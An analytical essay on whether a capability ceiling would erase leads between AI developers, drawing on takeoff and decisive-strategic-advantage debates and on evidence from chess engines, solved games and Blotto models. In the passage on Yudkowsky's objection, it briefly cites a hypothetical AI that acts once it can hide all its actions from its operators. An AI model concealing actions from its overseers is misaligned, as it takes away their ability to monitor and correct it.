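# Would a shared ceiling on AI capability make rival developers equal?

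## What is the argument that a capability ceiling would erase leads?

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and their governments increasingly treat the competition as a national matter. If AI capability has an upper limit, the leader will eventually reach it, the followers will reach it later, and after that nobody will be ahead. This is a reason to doubt the common assumption that whoever is ahead at the right moment could win a permanent advantage. Chess is a simple example. It is a finite game with a best possible way to play, and today's strongest programs, whoever wrote them, mostly draw with each other from the normal starting position.

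*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements into three camps and calls the rival view the "dominance doctrine". Its proponents predict that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They argue that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, a developer's pace of progress will depend on how good its AI already is, so a small lead can only grow. A ceiling would eventually stop that growth, but it is much less clear whether this would happen soon enough to matter.

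### What the leader stands to win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, called the prize a decisive strategic advantage: a level of superiority, technological and otherwise, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a very high bar. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still did not get the political outcomes it fought for. A country could be strong enough to win a war at great cost, or to get better terms in every negotiation, and still be far from a decisive strategic advantage. An argument that rules out only world domination does not rule out these lesser advantages.

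Bostrom's definition counts money, factories, territory and allies as well as technology. It is also relative to what everyone else has. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the subject, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The ceiling argument relies on this relativity, since even extraordinary AI gives its owner no obvious advantage over a rival whose AI is just as good.

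A leader that fully used its advantage could create a singleton. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes this as a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. The relevant alternative is a multipolar outcome, a lasting situation in which several actors hold comparable power and none can dictate to the rest.

"Lead" is ambiguous too. The time lead is how long a follower takes to reach the leader's current level. The capability gap is the difference in level between them at one moment. Suppose a follower is always six months behind. If the usefulness of AI doubles every three months, the follower has a quarter of what the leader has. If progress has nearly stopped, the follower has almost as much as the leader, despite still being six months behind. Power depends mostly on the gap. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in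 ASI Deterrence* applies this to the United States and China. It argues that reaching superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work) a week early would not automatically bring supremacy, and that China would be unlikely to lose its standing as long as its AI stayed nearly as good.

### The argument in six steps

A capability ceiling is a level that a system cannot exceed, and a shared ceiling is one that is the same for all competing developers. The argument then goes like this:

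1. AI capability has an upper limit.
2. Rival developers face the same limit.
3. Progress slows as a developer gets near the limit.
4. Followers therefore close the capability gap.
5. Developers with equally capable AI have equal power.
6. So no developer gains a decisive strategic advantage, the outcome is multipolar, and winning the race is worth little.

Nobody seems to have published all six steps as a single argument. They combine pieces that different people wrote for different purposes. The closest to a full statement is a reader's comment on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, in a discussion of wars between alien civilisations. The commenter thinks invasions are most likely to succeed when the two sides differ greatly in technology or resources, then raises the possibility that differences in technology would be rare because civilisations soon mature and run into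 physical limits. This covers roughly steps 1 to 4, though the commenter thought the argument was probably mistaken.

80,000 Hours' *War in space* starts from a similar premise, in which two civilisations each fill a galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. Equal technology does not settle who would win a war between them, because that depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Mateusz considers a US–China race that never produces the decisive weapon. Both sides make steady, mostly symmetric progress, neither dares to strike first, and the result looks like the Cold War. This resembles step 6, but Mateusz assumes that the prize is out of reach, not that a ceiling equalises the two sides.

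The argument depends mostly on steps 2 and 5, and on a question of timing that step 4 obscures. Step 1 is hard to deny, but it proves very little by itself because the conclusion depends on where the limit lies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, grants in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that nobody knows the limits of science, but adds that a decisive military advantage would take "no godlike advances". If he is right, a leader could become capable enough to dominate its rivals before reaching the ceiling, and the ceiling would then come too late to help them.

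Step 3 requires the leader's progress to flatten out, which is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that each gain takes more resources. A post from CITP, Princeton's centre for information technology policy, describes chess programs whose strength rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Diminishing returns of this kind don't close a gap. If strength rises by the same amount every year, a follower who is one year behind always stays one year's gain behind.

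Step 5 looks like the weakest of the six. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay about a RAND report that models competition between a leader and a follower, separates AI capability from the use of AI across the economy and from computing infrastructure. Efficiency gains can close the gap in capability without closing the gaps in use and infrastructure, and a country that puts AI to work sooner can reinvest what it earns. Greater capability also doesn't always bring greater power. Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, that one AI system could outperform the rest of humanity combined and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because many parties would each control their own copies of it.

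The last conclusion in step 6 needs more support than the others, because even if no developer can dominate the world, the first to reach the ceiling may profit for years or set terms that outlast its lead.

### Where the parts come from

Bostrom linked the speed of AI progress to the number of serious contenders. He used "takeoff" for the rise from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. According to Hanson's 2014 review on Overcoming Bias, Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries, and he thought a slow takeoff less likely. In Grace's summary, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its capability is far enough ahead of the other projects', and a faster takeoff widens that gap. Historically, leading projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of the next.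 So if takeoff lasts a week and the nearest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. If takeoff lasts thirty years, the rival and probably many others will be going through it at the same time as the leader.

Bostrom defines an AI's rate of improvement as optimisation power (the effort and skill that go into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how strongly the system resists further improvement). *Superintelligence 6*, another chapter summary, explains that he expected rapid improvement because he thought optimisation power would grow faster once the AI itself did much of the improving, and recalcitrance would fall. In these terms, a ceiling is a level at which recalcitrance becomes infinite.

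This means that a ceiling could equalise rivals even after a fast takeoff, since it stays in place however quickly the leader reaches it. But if the climb takes a week and the leader has a six-month head start, the leader will be alone at the ceiling for six months. The argument is only as strong as the reasons for thinking that the leader could not, or would not, do anything irreversible in that time.

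Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection to Bostrom's picture. Hanson could not see how a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources would out-innovate everyone else combined, as the picture requires. He takes intelligence to be the ability to do many mental tasks, each of which depends on many well-made parts, so there is no one place to improve it. Christiano, in a guest section of Grace's post, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. (The leading developers' budgets have grown a great deal since 2014, which shrinks the multiple in proportion.) Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, added that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the technology itself. Somebody will therefore have slightly worse AI before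 anyone has the incredibly powerful kind, and the slightly worse AI will already bring military capabilities almost as great.

The conclusion is that there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader, and that coalitions will form to balance whoever is in front. Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrases it this way in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, then argues against it. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* explains why the leader could not simply win. The runners-up have AI that is almost as capable, so they can fight back, and they soon reach the leader's current level, though the leader has moved on by then.

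None of this requires a ceiling. In the gradualist picture, the leader may stay ahead forever, but never by much. A ceiling would stop the leader from advancing further, so rivals could catch up.

An objection that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made to Christiano applies to both arguments. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky says that nearly equal technology does not imply nearly equal impact. He gives the example of an AI that waits if it can hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators, but acts if it can hide all of them. He adds that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10 per cent of the human effect on the world. Similarly, a follower could be very close to a capability ceiling and still be below a threshold that matters. Yudkowsky's examples show only that such thresholds can exist, and how common they are is an empirical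 question.

### Three kinds of ceiling

What sets the limit matters a great deal. Some tasks have a best possible performance. Two careful players always draw at noughts and crosses, however intelligent they are. Every chess position also has a best possible result, although finding it is enormously harder. Practical tasks can have similar limits. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* gives a military example. An AI that could simulate a battle in great detail might find the route through prepared defences with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be substantial. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses long-range weather forecasting, where the number of available measurements limits accuracy. It suggests that similar limits might apply to predicting human societies, but warns against reading too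 much into this, since people may be far from the limit.

A resource ceiling is the most capability anyone could get from a given stock of chips with the best possible software. It may well bind earlier than the other ceilings, but a developer can raise it by buying more chips. It is also barely shared, because two developers with identical software and very different data centres have different ceilings. This is a direct problem for step 2.

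The most ambitious claim is that general intelligence has a maximum that no mind could exceed. If physics sets that maximum, it is the same for every developer. But if intelligence is just ability averaged over many tasks, as Hanson defines it, it would have no separate limit. General capability would level off only once most of the important tasks had reached their own limits, and there is no guarantee that they would do so at about the same time, or soon.

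So the ceilings that are easiest to demonstrate apply to particular tasks, and the least is known about the kind that would support the whole argument.

### A ceiling or copying

Rivals can also end up alike because they copy each other. Bostrom's paper on openness argues that if every developer has access to the same algorithms, or even the same source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More actors can then run AI close to the best available, and it becomes harder for any one of them to pull away. This can happen without a limit on capability, because followers can stay close to an advancing frontier as long as they keep receiving what the leader discovers.

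A leader can respond to copying by keeping its discoveries secret, tightening security or stopping publication, and a gap can open again. Secrecy doesn't help against a true ceiling, because the leader has nothing better left to hide. Copying also equalises less than it seems to. The Modern War Institute at West Point compares a freely available model to a free recipe, since every organisation still needs its own kitchen. Because computing power can largely be bought, Bostrom expects equal access to algorithms to tie influence over the future more closely to the wealth and power people already have, which is close to the opposite of step 5.

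Rival models can converge because they are nearing a ceiling or because developers are copying the leader, and the two are easy to confuse from outside. ARPU reported that David Luan, as head of Amazon's AGI research lab, argued that all the major language models were converging on a similar level, which fits either explanation. The leader's own rate of progress helps tell them apart. Near a ceiling, the best system stops improving much and the others catch up. With copying, the best system can keep improving quickly while the others follow a short distance behind, and the size of that gap depends on how well the leader keeps its secrets.

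## What happened as chess engines approached perfect play?

Nobody has solved chess, so nobody can say exactly how far the best engines (chess-playing programs) are from perfect play. But they seem close enough to test the claim that rivals near a shared ceiling become equal. Results from the normal starting position strongly support that claim, but one engine has stayed on top for years, which fits the claim less well.

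### Correspondence chess

The clearest convergence is in correspondence chess, where a single game can last for years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines and spend days or weeks on a move. A world championship final is therefore roughly a contest between the best engines, given a great deal of time and run by people skilled at using them.

These finals have almost stopped producing wins. The 34th began in December 2024, and by late August 2026, 54 per cent of its games had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). In the 33rd final, 126 of the 136 games were draws. The other ten were wins because one player, the former world champion A.S. Dronov, died during the event. The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

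Jon Edwards won the 32nd title outright with two wins and 14 draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) admits to "considerable fortune", since one win came from an opponent's clerical error. The other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, according to The Spectator Australia's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). Apart from those oddities, the other 120 games in the final produced one ordinary win. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one game that still ended in a draw.

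Winning used to be much easier. Hans Berliner took the 5th championship with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. In a final that began in 2009, the champion won six of his 16 games (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*). By 2019 the draw rate in the 30th final was 93 per cent (Chess-brabo, *Computers achieve autonomy part 2*, 2019). Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts the rate at around 98 per cent in many of today's tournaments.

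This has made it hard to rank the players. Draws gave the federation's old rating system little information, so ratings at the top stagnated and the best players became difficult to tell apart. The federation asked for a replacement in 2021, according to the new system's designer (Glickman, 2025, *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*). Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, has organised a test of another remedy, a scoring system that gives more points for a draw with extra material than for an equal draw. The hope is that draws still reflect some difference in skill.

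Engines show the same tendency under controlled conditions. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Under the normal rules and several altered versions, the program played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. The share of draws rose with thinking time under every set of rules. This result would be expected if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, and more thinking removes losing mistakes.

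Draw rates don't measure skill alone, though. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) gives rates of up to 65–75 per cent for elite human players and 95 per cent for top engines. But it also links an unusually low human rate in recent games to the 2026 Candidates Tournament, where a win was worth far more than a draw. People can also agree to a draw because it is safe. A draw shows only that neither side made a mistake the opponent could turn into a win, so it doesn't prove that both played perfectly.

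### How high could a rating go?

If the weaker side can always draw, ratings have a limit too. An Elo rating is a scale of playing strength on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. Count a win as one point and a draw as half a point, and let s be the share of the points that a player takes from an opponent. Rearranged slightly, the formula in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), which uses chess engines as its test case, is:

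rating difference = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

A player who scores 50 per cent has the same rating as the opponent. A score of 64 per cent means a lead of 100 points, and 99 per cent means a lead of about 800. The formula has no maximum, since the lead keeps growing as the score approaches 100 per cent. But no player, however skilled, can score close to 100 per cent against an opponent who keeps drawing.

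Regan (2012) argued in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium* that chess ratings have a limit just under 3600. The argument assumes that a human player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and would lose the rest. The perfect player would then score 99 per cent, which corresponds to a rating about 800 points higher. The weak part is the draw rate, which Regan assumed and did not measure. If the human could draw only one game in five hundred, the same calculation would give a limit of 4000.

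He also estimated the rating of perfect play in a second way. He took games by players with known ratings, had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate their options at each move, and fitted a model of how much value players at each level lose on average. The average error was about 0.088 for players rated 2200 and 0.057 for players rated 2700, on a scale based on the value of a pawn. A straight line fitted to six rating levels gives a rating of 3571 minus 15,413 times the average error, so perfect play, with zero error, would have a rating of 3571.

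This extends the line almost 900 points beyond the strongest players in the fit, and the line may not stay straight. "No error" also means no error that Rybka 3 could detect at the modest search depth Regan used. Today's engines are far stronger and would find mistakes that Rybka 3 missed. Regan presented the figure as relative to that engine, and it can't support a much stronger claim.

The more recent figure of 4000 has less support. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, Friedel (2026) argues that a program that calculates deeply enough can steer any game to at least a draw, so even a better opponent can't take more than half the points from it. Friedel, a co-founder of the chess company ChessBase, asked ChatGPT to guess his reasoning, and it gave much the same argument. This is a decent reason to expect a limit, but nobody in the exchange calculated where it is. One reader commented that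 around 2010 he had extrapolated the rising draw rates in computer games and got about 3800, and that 3700 now seemed a bit more accurate.

Subtracting today's best rating from any of these numbers does not give the remaining distance to perfect play, because Elo ratings describe results within one community of players. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* notes that human tournaments and engine rating lists use the same units, but 1800 on one is not the same as 1800 on another. Stockfish, the strongest engine of recent years, is rated about 3650 on one large engine list, but this does not refute Regan's 3571 or show that Stockfish is 350 points short of Friedel's limit. Perfect play also may not correspond to a single rating. Two programs could both avoid every losing mistake, while one set more traps, beat weak opponents more often and earned a higher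 rating. A ceiling on chess ratings very probably exists, but the published estimates of it are rough guesses.

### The engine championship

Stockfish keeps winning the best-known tournament for chess engines, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). If the best engines were all practically at the ceiling, the title should change hands more or less at random. Each season ends with a long match between the top two engines, now 100 games. Chessdom, the site that organises TCEC, reported that Stockfish won season 29 in 2026 by 59 points to 41. It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row and its nineteenth in total. If the two finalists had been equally strong every time, Stockfish would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of winning all twelve finals.

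These are some of the finals that Stockfish won, with the Elo gap that each score implies:

| Season | Ended | Runner-up | Wins | Draws | Losses | Score | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Dec 2016 | Houdini | 17 | 75 | 8 | 54.5–45.5 | 31 |
| 11 | Apr 2018 | Houdini | 20 | 78 | 2 | 59–41 | 63 |
| 14 | Feb 2019 | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5–49.5 | 3 |
| 20 | Feb 2021 | Leela Chess Zero | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53–47 | 21 |
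| 24 | Apr 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 20 | 64 | 16 | 52–48 | 14 |
| 27 | Jan 2025 | Leela Chess Zero | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5–41.5 | 60 |
| 29 | Apr 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59–41 | 63 |

Between seasons 14 and 29 the number of draws fell from 81 to 36 because the organisers changed the starting positions. The fall, which is the opposite of what happened in correspondence chess, does not show that engines were moving away from perfect play.

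Instead of starting these finals from the normal position, the organisers choose the first several moves to give one colour an advantage. Each engine then plays the position once as White and once as Black, which keeps the match fair. TCEC says in its openings FAQ that very strong, closely matched engines with plenty of time would otherwise draw nearly 90 per cent of their games. Stockfish's developers describe a draw rate approaching 100 per cent from balanced openings. TCEC adds that a final with 95 draws might be decided by three wins to two, which could easily be luck.

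According to Chess-brabo, organisers of computer tournaments first imposed openings for variety, because engines kept repeating the same lines. TCEC then tried to reduce draws without favouring either colour. *The Superfinal*, a forum post by the person who picked the openings then, describes selecting balanced ones that had historically produced fewer draws, and estimates that this could cut the draw rate by 15–20 per cent. The season 8 final in 2015 still had 89 draws in 100 games, and Chess-brabo dates the search for more decisive openings from that match. Jeroen Noomen took over choosing the final's openings before season 9, so the deliberate use of unbalanced positions there seems to have begun in 2016.

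The positions have since become much more lopsided. Traditional engines usually put White's advantage in the normal starting position at the equivalent of 0.15 to 0.20 pawns. Noomen's openings for the season 28 final mostly gave one side an advantage of 0.90 to 1.10 pawns. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes this range as the edge between a win and a draw. Only 43 of the 100 games in that final were draws.

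Many of the extra wins cancel out, because a pair of games ends 1–1 if each engine wins with the favoured colour. To win a pair, an engine usually has to win from the better side and draw from the worse one. Halfway through the season 28 final, Leela had won eleven games but only two pairs (My TCEC Experience, *Season 28 superfinal games 41-50*, 2025). Stockfish's 23 losses in season 29 are therefore less serious than they look.

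Unbalanced openings can reveal small differences in skill that more balanced openings hide. Noomen arranged the openings of the season 20 final from least to most unbalanced. After 70 games, Stockfish and Leela had five wins each. Stockfish then won the last 30 games by nine wins to three, according to Sadler in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. That sample is small, and equal engines could produce the same result by chance, but the previous season's final had followed the same pattern. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes a match that was still level at game 51, after which the openings became more unbalanced and Stockfish went on to win by eighteen games to nine.

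Stockfish's 59 per cent score against Reckless in season 29 corresponds to an Elo gap of 400 × log₁₀(59/41), or about 63 points. The standard error for a 100-game match is at most about 35 points, so the result is fairly good evidence that Stockfish was stronger but poor evidence of how much stronger. Season 11 ended with the same score, and therefore the same 63-point gap, but with more than twice as many draws. Stockfish's developers also point out that carefully chosen unbalanced openings increase the measured Elo difference between the same two engines. The rise from 3 points in season 14 to 63 in season 29 therefore doesn't show that the leader's advantage is growing, because the opponent and the openings also changed.

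The order below first place is much less stable. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports that the gaps in the top division are closing, with six or more engines able to compete for a place in the next final, up from three. KomodoDragon, a former champion, dropped out of the top division in season 28, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish wins TCEC Premier Division, the Superfinal starts on Sunday*. Reckless, a relative newcomer, reached the final a season later. The engines below Stockfish have been catching up with each other, and probably with earlier versions of Stockfish. But Chessdom also found each season's Stockfish clearly stronger than the last, so Stockfish has not stopped at a ceiling while the others caught up.

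### Does extra computing time still win games?

TCEC's organisers supply the hardware, so a developer can't win there by buying a bigger computer. In time-odds matches, by contrast, two copies of the same program play each other and one gets more time per move, so only the amount of computing differs.

In October 2021, the computer-chess site rebel13.nl published a large set of matches in which engines played copies of themselves with unequal thinking time, using balanced openings. Stockfish 14 scored 55.4 per cent when it had two seconds per move and its copy had one. With sixteen seconds against one, it scored 66.8 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 120 Elo points. Komodo Dragon 2.5, then its closest rival, gained more from the same sixteenfold advantage, scoring 74.4 per cent. So an engine near the top of the rating lists could still lose many points to a copy of itself with more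 time.

But each doubling tends to bring less than the one before, and the strongest engines gain the least. These are the Elo gains from doubling the time per move for three of the eleven engines on the site:

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 |
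| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 |

Stockfish 14 drew 89 per cent of its games against itself when one side had sixteen seconds and the other had eight. The figures are noisy, as the rise from 15 to 24 shows, and the games were very fast and ran on a single processor core. Still, the pattern looks like what a ceiling would produce. Each doubling of computing time helps Fruit by about the same amount, but helps Stockfish 14 much less after the first few.

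Correspondence players use many more doublings of computation. In the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, Uski (2023) wrote that one finalist, Tansel Turgut, "obviously" had a machine that could run 256 processor threads at once. If that was true, it didn't help much. Turgut drew every game except the one against Dronov and shared the title with nine others. One player's hardware is weak evidence, but it fits the trend in the time-odds matches. Extra computing power gives an advantage in fast games but helps very little when everyone already has enough.

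### Shared tools

Some of this convergence comes from copying. Uski attributed the draws in the 33rd final to all 17 players using versions of Stockfish, which anyone can download for free. If he is right, the finalists reached near-perfect play by consulting the same program rather than by each finding their own way to it.

Sharing an engine explains the equal scores better than it explains the draws. Two players who rely on the same weak engine should also score about 50 per cent each, but by trading wins. In rebel13.nl's matches, engines rated below 3000 drew only about 35 to 60 per cent of their games against copies of themselves with double the time. For nearly every game to be a draw, the shared engine must also be strong. The correspondence finals therefore reflect both copying and a ceiling, and they can't show how equal independent rivals would have become.

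Shared tools may have had a similar effect on people who can't consult an engine during play. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) examines the draw rate in classical human chess, which was roughly flat from 2015 to early 2020. In September 2020 the Stockfish developers released a free version about 130 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 11. In 36 of the next 38 months, the draw rate was higher than in any month of the pre-pandemic sample. A natural explanation is that players prepared better by using the same engine, but the researchers couldn't observe who used it. The release also came during the Covid interruption, when other habits may have changed.

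Engine developers also borrow from each other. Stockfish grew out of an earlier open-source engine called Glaurung, and its neural-network method for judging positions builds on work by programmers of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish's own code is public. TCEC has banned several engines as clones or over allegations of plagiarism. This borrowing and copying must make the top engines more alike than they would be if every team worked in secret.

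It also makes Stockfish's record more surprising. Its rivals can read the code, test it and learn from nearly everything the project discovers, but none has won a TCEC season title since the first half of 2020. The most likely reason is that Stockfish's development process is hard to copy. Volunteers lend the project their computers to test proposed changes, and those machines have played more than ten billion games. Stockfish has usually improved again by the time a rival has absorbed one version.

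Chess therefore supports only part of the argument for equality at a ceiling. Given enough time, nearly all strong engines draw from a balanced start, even those with better hardware or a slightly better program. Some engines are still stronger than others, though, and the difference shows in the results when a game starts close to the line between a draw and a win.

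## Would real-world competition between equally skilled systems also end in stalemate?

Strong chess engines draw with each other partly because they play well and partly because of how chess works. Both sides start with identical pieces, and neither can bring in extra ones during the game. The rules never change, and both players see the whole board. They take turns, so neither can gain an advantage by moving more often. The starting position is also very probably a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

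Competition between AI developers, or between the countries that use their systems, is much less constrained than chess. One side may have ten times as many chips, work in secret, act faster or invent something that nobody had thought possible. Other games suggest that the draws in chess depend a great deal on the rules and the starting forces, as well as on skill. If skill alone produced them, equally capable AI systems would reach a stalemate whatever advantages their owners had.

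### Perfect play can still produce a winner

Game theorists call the result of perfect play by both sides the value of a game. Every finite game with two opposing players, alternating moves, full information and no element of chance has a value. Either one player can force a win, or both can force at least a draw. In principle, anyone could find the value by working backwards from the final positions, giving each earlier position the best result the player to move can reach. In practice this takes far too long for chess, but researchers have found the values of some simpler games.

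In 2007, a team led by Jonathan Schaeffer proved that checkers is a draw with perfect play, after a project that lasted 18 years and used as many as 200 computers at once. Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four, is a win for the first player, as James Allen and Victor Allis independently showed in October 1988. When two perfect players compete at Connect Four, the one who moves first always wins, even though they are equally skilled.

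Small changes to a game can change its outcome under perfect play. Losing chess uses the ordinary board and pieces, but players must capture whenever they can and try to lose all their own pieces. White can force a win. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, a draw is impossible. The first player can force a win on a square board, but if the board is one row longer in one direction, the player with the shorter distance to cover can force a win even when moving second.

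As players approach perfection, their results approach the result of perfect play, which may be a win for one side. Engines in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) swap sides and play again from the same opening, but a country that enters an AI race with fewer chips can't swap positions with its rival.

### Equal skill with unequal resources

Two systems are equally skilled if each would do as well as the other in the same position. Their owners are equally powerful only if the owners' actual positions are also about equally good. This distinction is easy to miss in chess because both players start with the same sixteen pieces.

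The Colonel Blotto game separates the two. Two commanders each divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's choices. Whoever sends more troops to a field wins it, and each commander tries to win as many fields as possible. The mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921 and solved it for equal armies on three fields. *The Colonel Blotto game* (Roberson, 2006) solved it for unequal armies on three or more fields.

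Suppose there are ten equally valuable fields, and the armies have 60 and 40 troops. A fixed plan would be a mistake for either commander, because an opponent who guessed it could send slightly more troops to the right places. Both therefore have to randomise. Roberson and Kvasov (2008), in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game*, give formulas for how often each side should send each number of troops. With these armies, the best strategies are:

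- The stronger side sends each field a random number of troops between 0 and 12, with every amount equally likely. The average is 6 per field, which uses all 60.
- The weaker side leaves each field empty a third of the time, and otherwise also picks a random number between 0 and 12. The average is 4 per field, which uses all 40.

When the weaker side contests a field, it wins half the time, as an equal opponent would. But it has the resources to contest only two thirds of the fields, so it expects to win 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of all fields.

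Better strategy cannot raise this share against an opponent who plays perfectly. Each soldier that the weaker side sends to a field, up to twelve, adds 1/12 to its chance of winning there. Forty soldiers therefore win an average of 40/12, or three and a third, of the ten fields, however the commander spreads them out within that limit. Both sides have reached the ceiling on skill, but one still wins twice as many fields as the other on average.

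If the weaker side has X troops and the stronger side has Y, the general result is:

weaker side's expected share of the fields = X / (2Y)

*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), a survey of these games, states that with n equally valuable fields, the formula holds when X/Y is between 2/n and 1. For 40 troops against 60, that means at least three fields. Three is on the boundary between two of the original theorems. Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, corrected which theorem applies there, and the correct theorem also gives a third.

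When both sides play perfectly, the weaker side's share of the fields is also smaller than its share of the troops. With 40 per cent of the troops it gets 33 per cent of the fields, and with 20 per cent it gets only 12.5 per cent, provided there are enough fields for the formula to apply.

Better information may not make up for having fewer forces either. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) examines a version in which the weaker commander knows what each field is worth and the stronger one knows only the probabilities. With two fields, the weaker side never comes out ahead, because the stronger commander can send more than the opponent's entire army to whichever field looks more valuable and so secure at least half of the expected prize.

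Equal resources don't guarantee a balanced result, because the two sides may need to achieve different things. Paarporn and Marden describe a game in which a defender must protect every target and an attacker needs to break through at only one. Each side has to keep to its budget only on average. With ten targets and equal budgets, the defender succeeds 5 per cent of the time when both sides play perfectly. It would need ten times the attacker's budget for an even chance.

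The ordinary game with equal armies looks more like a stalemate, since each side expects to win half the fields on average. But in any single round on three fields, barring ties, one side wins at least two. The results would probably be close to even over a hundred rounds, but if the contest happens only once, one side will lose.

In one version of Blotto, unequal armies can do equally well. Roberson and Kvasov let the commanders keep the value of any troops they don't send. Suppose each of the ten fields is worth as much as 7 troops, so the whole prize is worth 70. Neither side then wants to send more than 35 troops on average. Armies of 40 and 60 are both larger than that, and each side wins half the fields. Correspondence chess seems to have reached a similar point with computing power.

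But if each field is worth 20 troops, both commanders send everything they have, and the weaker side is back to a third. In this model, extra resources stop mattering only when the prize is small compared with what both sides can commit. This weakens the ceiling argument, which is mainly about a very large prize. Rivals competing for world domination would probably commit nearly everything.

Blotto is too simple for these fractions to serve as forecasts. It has one kind of resource, one round of play and no way to turn a captured field into a larger army. But it shows that equal skill doesn't guarantee equal power, even in a game this simple, where neither side makes a mistake.

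### How much can skill make up for?

A more skilled player can overcome a large disadvantage. The Leela Chess Zero project has adapted its engine to play people with some of its own pieces missing. On 29 November 2025, it played 19 strong players at a chess club in Jerusalem. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela played at blitz speed (a few minutes for the whole game) and handled up to twelve games at once on a home computer.

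Leela started without one of its rooks in 31 of the 38 games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that the engine won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2166. It therefore scored 71 per cent of the points. The opponents included two international masters, who hold the title just below grandmaster.

The project estimates that a player rated about 2400, a typical international master, would break even with an extra rook in a slow game. With an extra knight, the break-even rating is about 2600, a strong grandmaster. These figures are rough. Leela's results at rook odds corresponded to a rating of 2321 against the whole field and 2417 against the titled players, and many opponents were young and probably better than their ratings suggested. The event provided very little evidence about knight odds, since Leela played only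 two such games, winning both.

Starting without a rook is normally hopeless, and a perfect opponent would win every time. Leela won by keeping the positions complicated until its opponents made mistakes, but they didn't have to play badly to lose. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, scores how accurately people play. Nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent.

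The rook matters more when people have time to think. Playing blitz without its rook against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9, which corresponds to a rating of about 2900. The project's estimate for slow games is 500 points lower. Leela starts with the same disadvantage in both cases, but people make fewer mistakes when they have more time, so it is harder for the engine to recover.

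A public challenge in March 2026 had a similar result with an even larger handicap. Leela gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights, and the organisers offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish 30 consecutive blitz games with a plus score. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only Jeffery Xiong, an elite grandmaster, succeeded, scoring 20 to 14 in total. After Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, the organisers allowed slower games with an extra second per move, and even Xiong needed these to win the challenge. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who ran the challenge, expected Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every additional minute.

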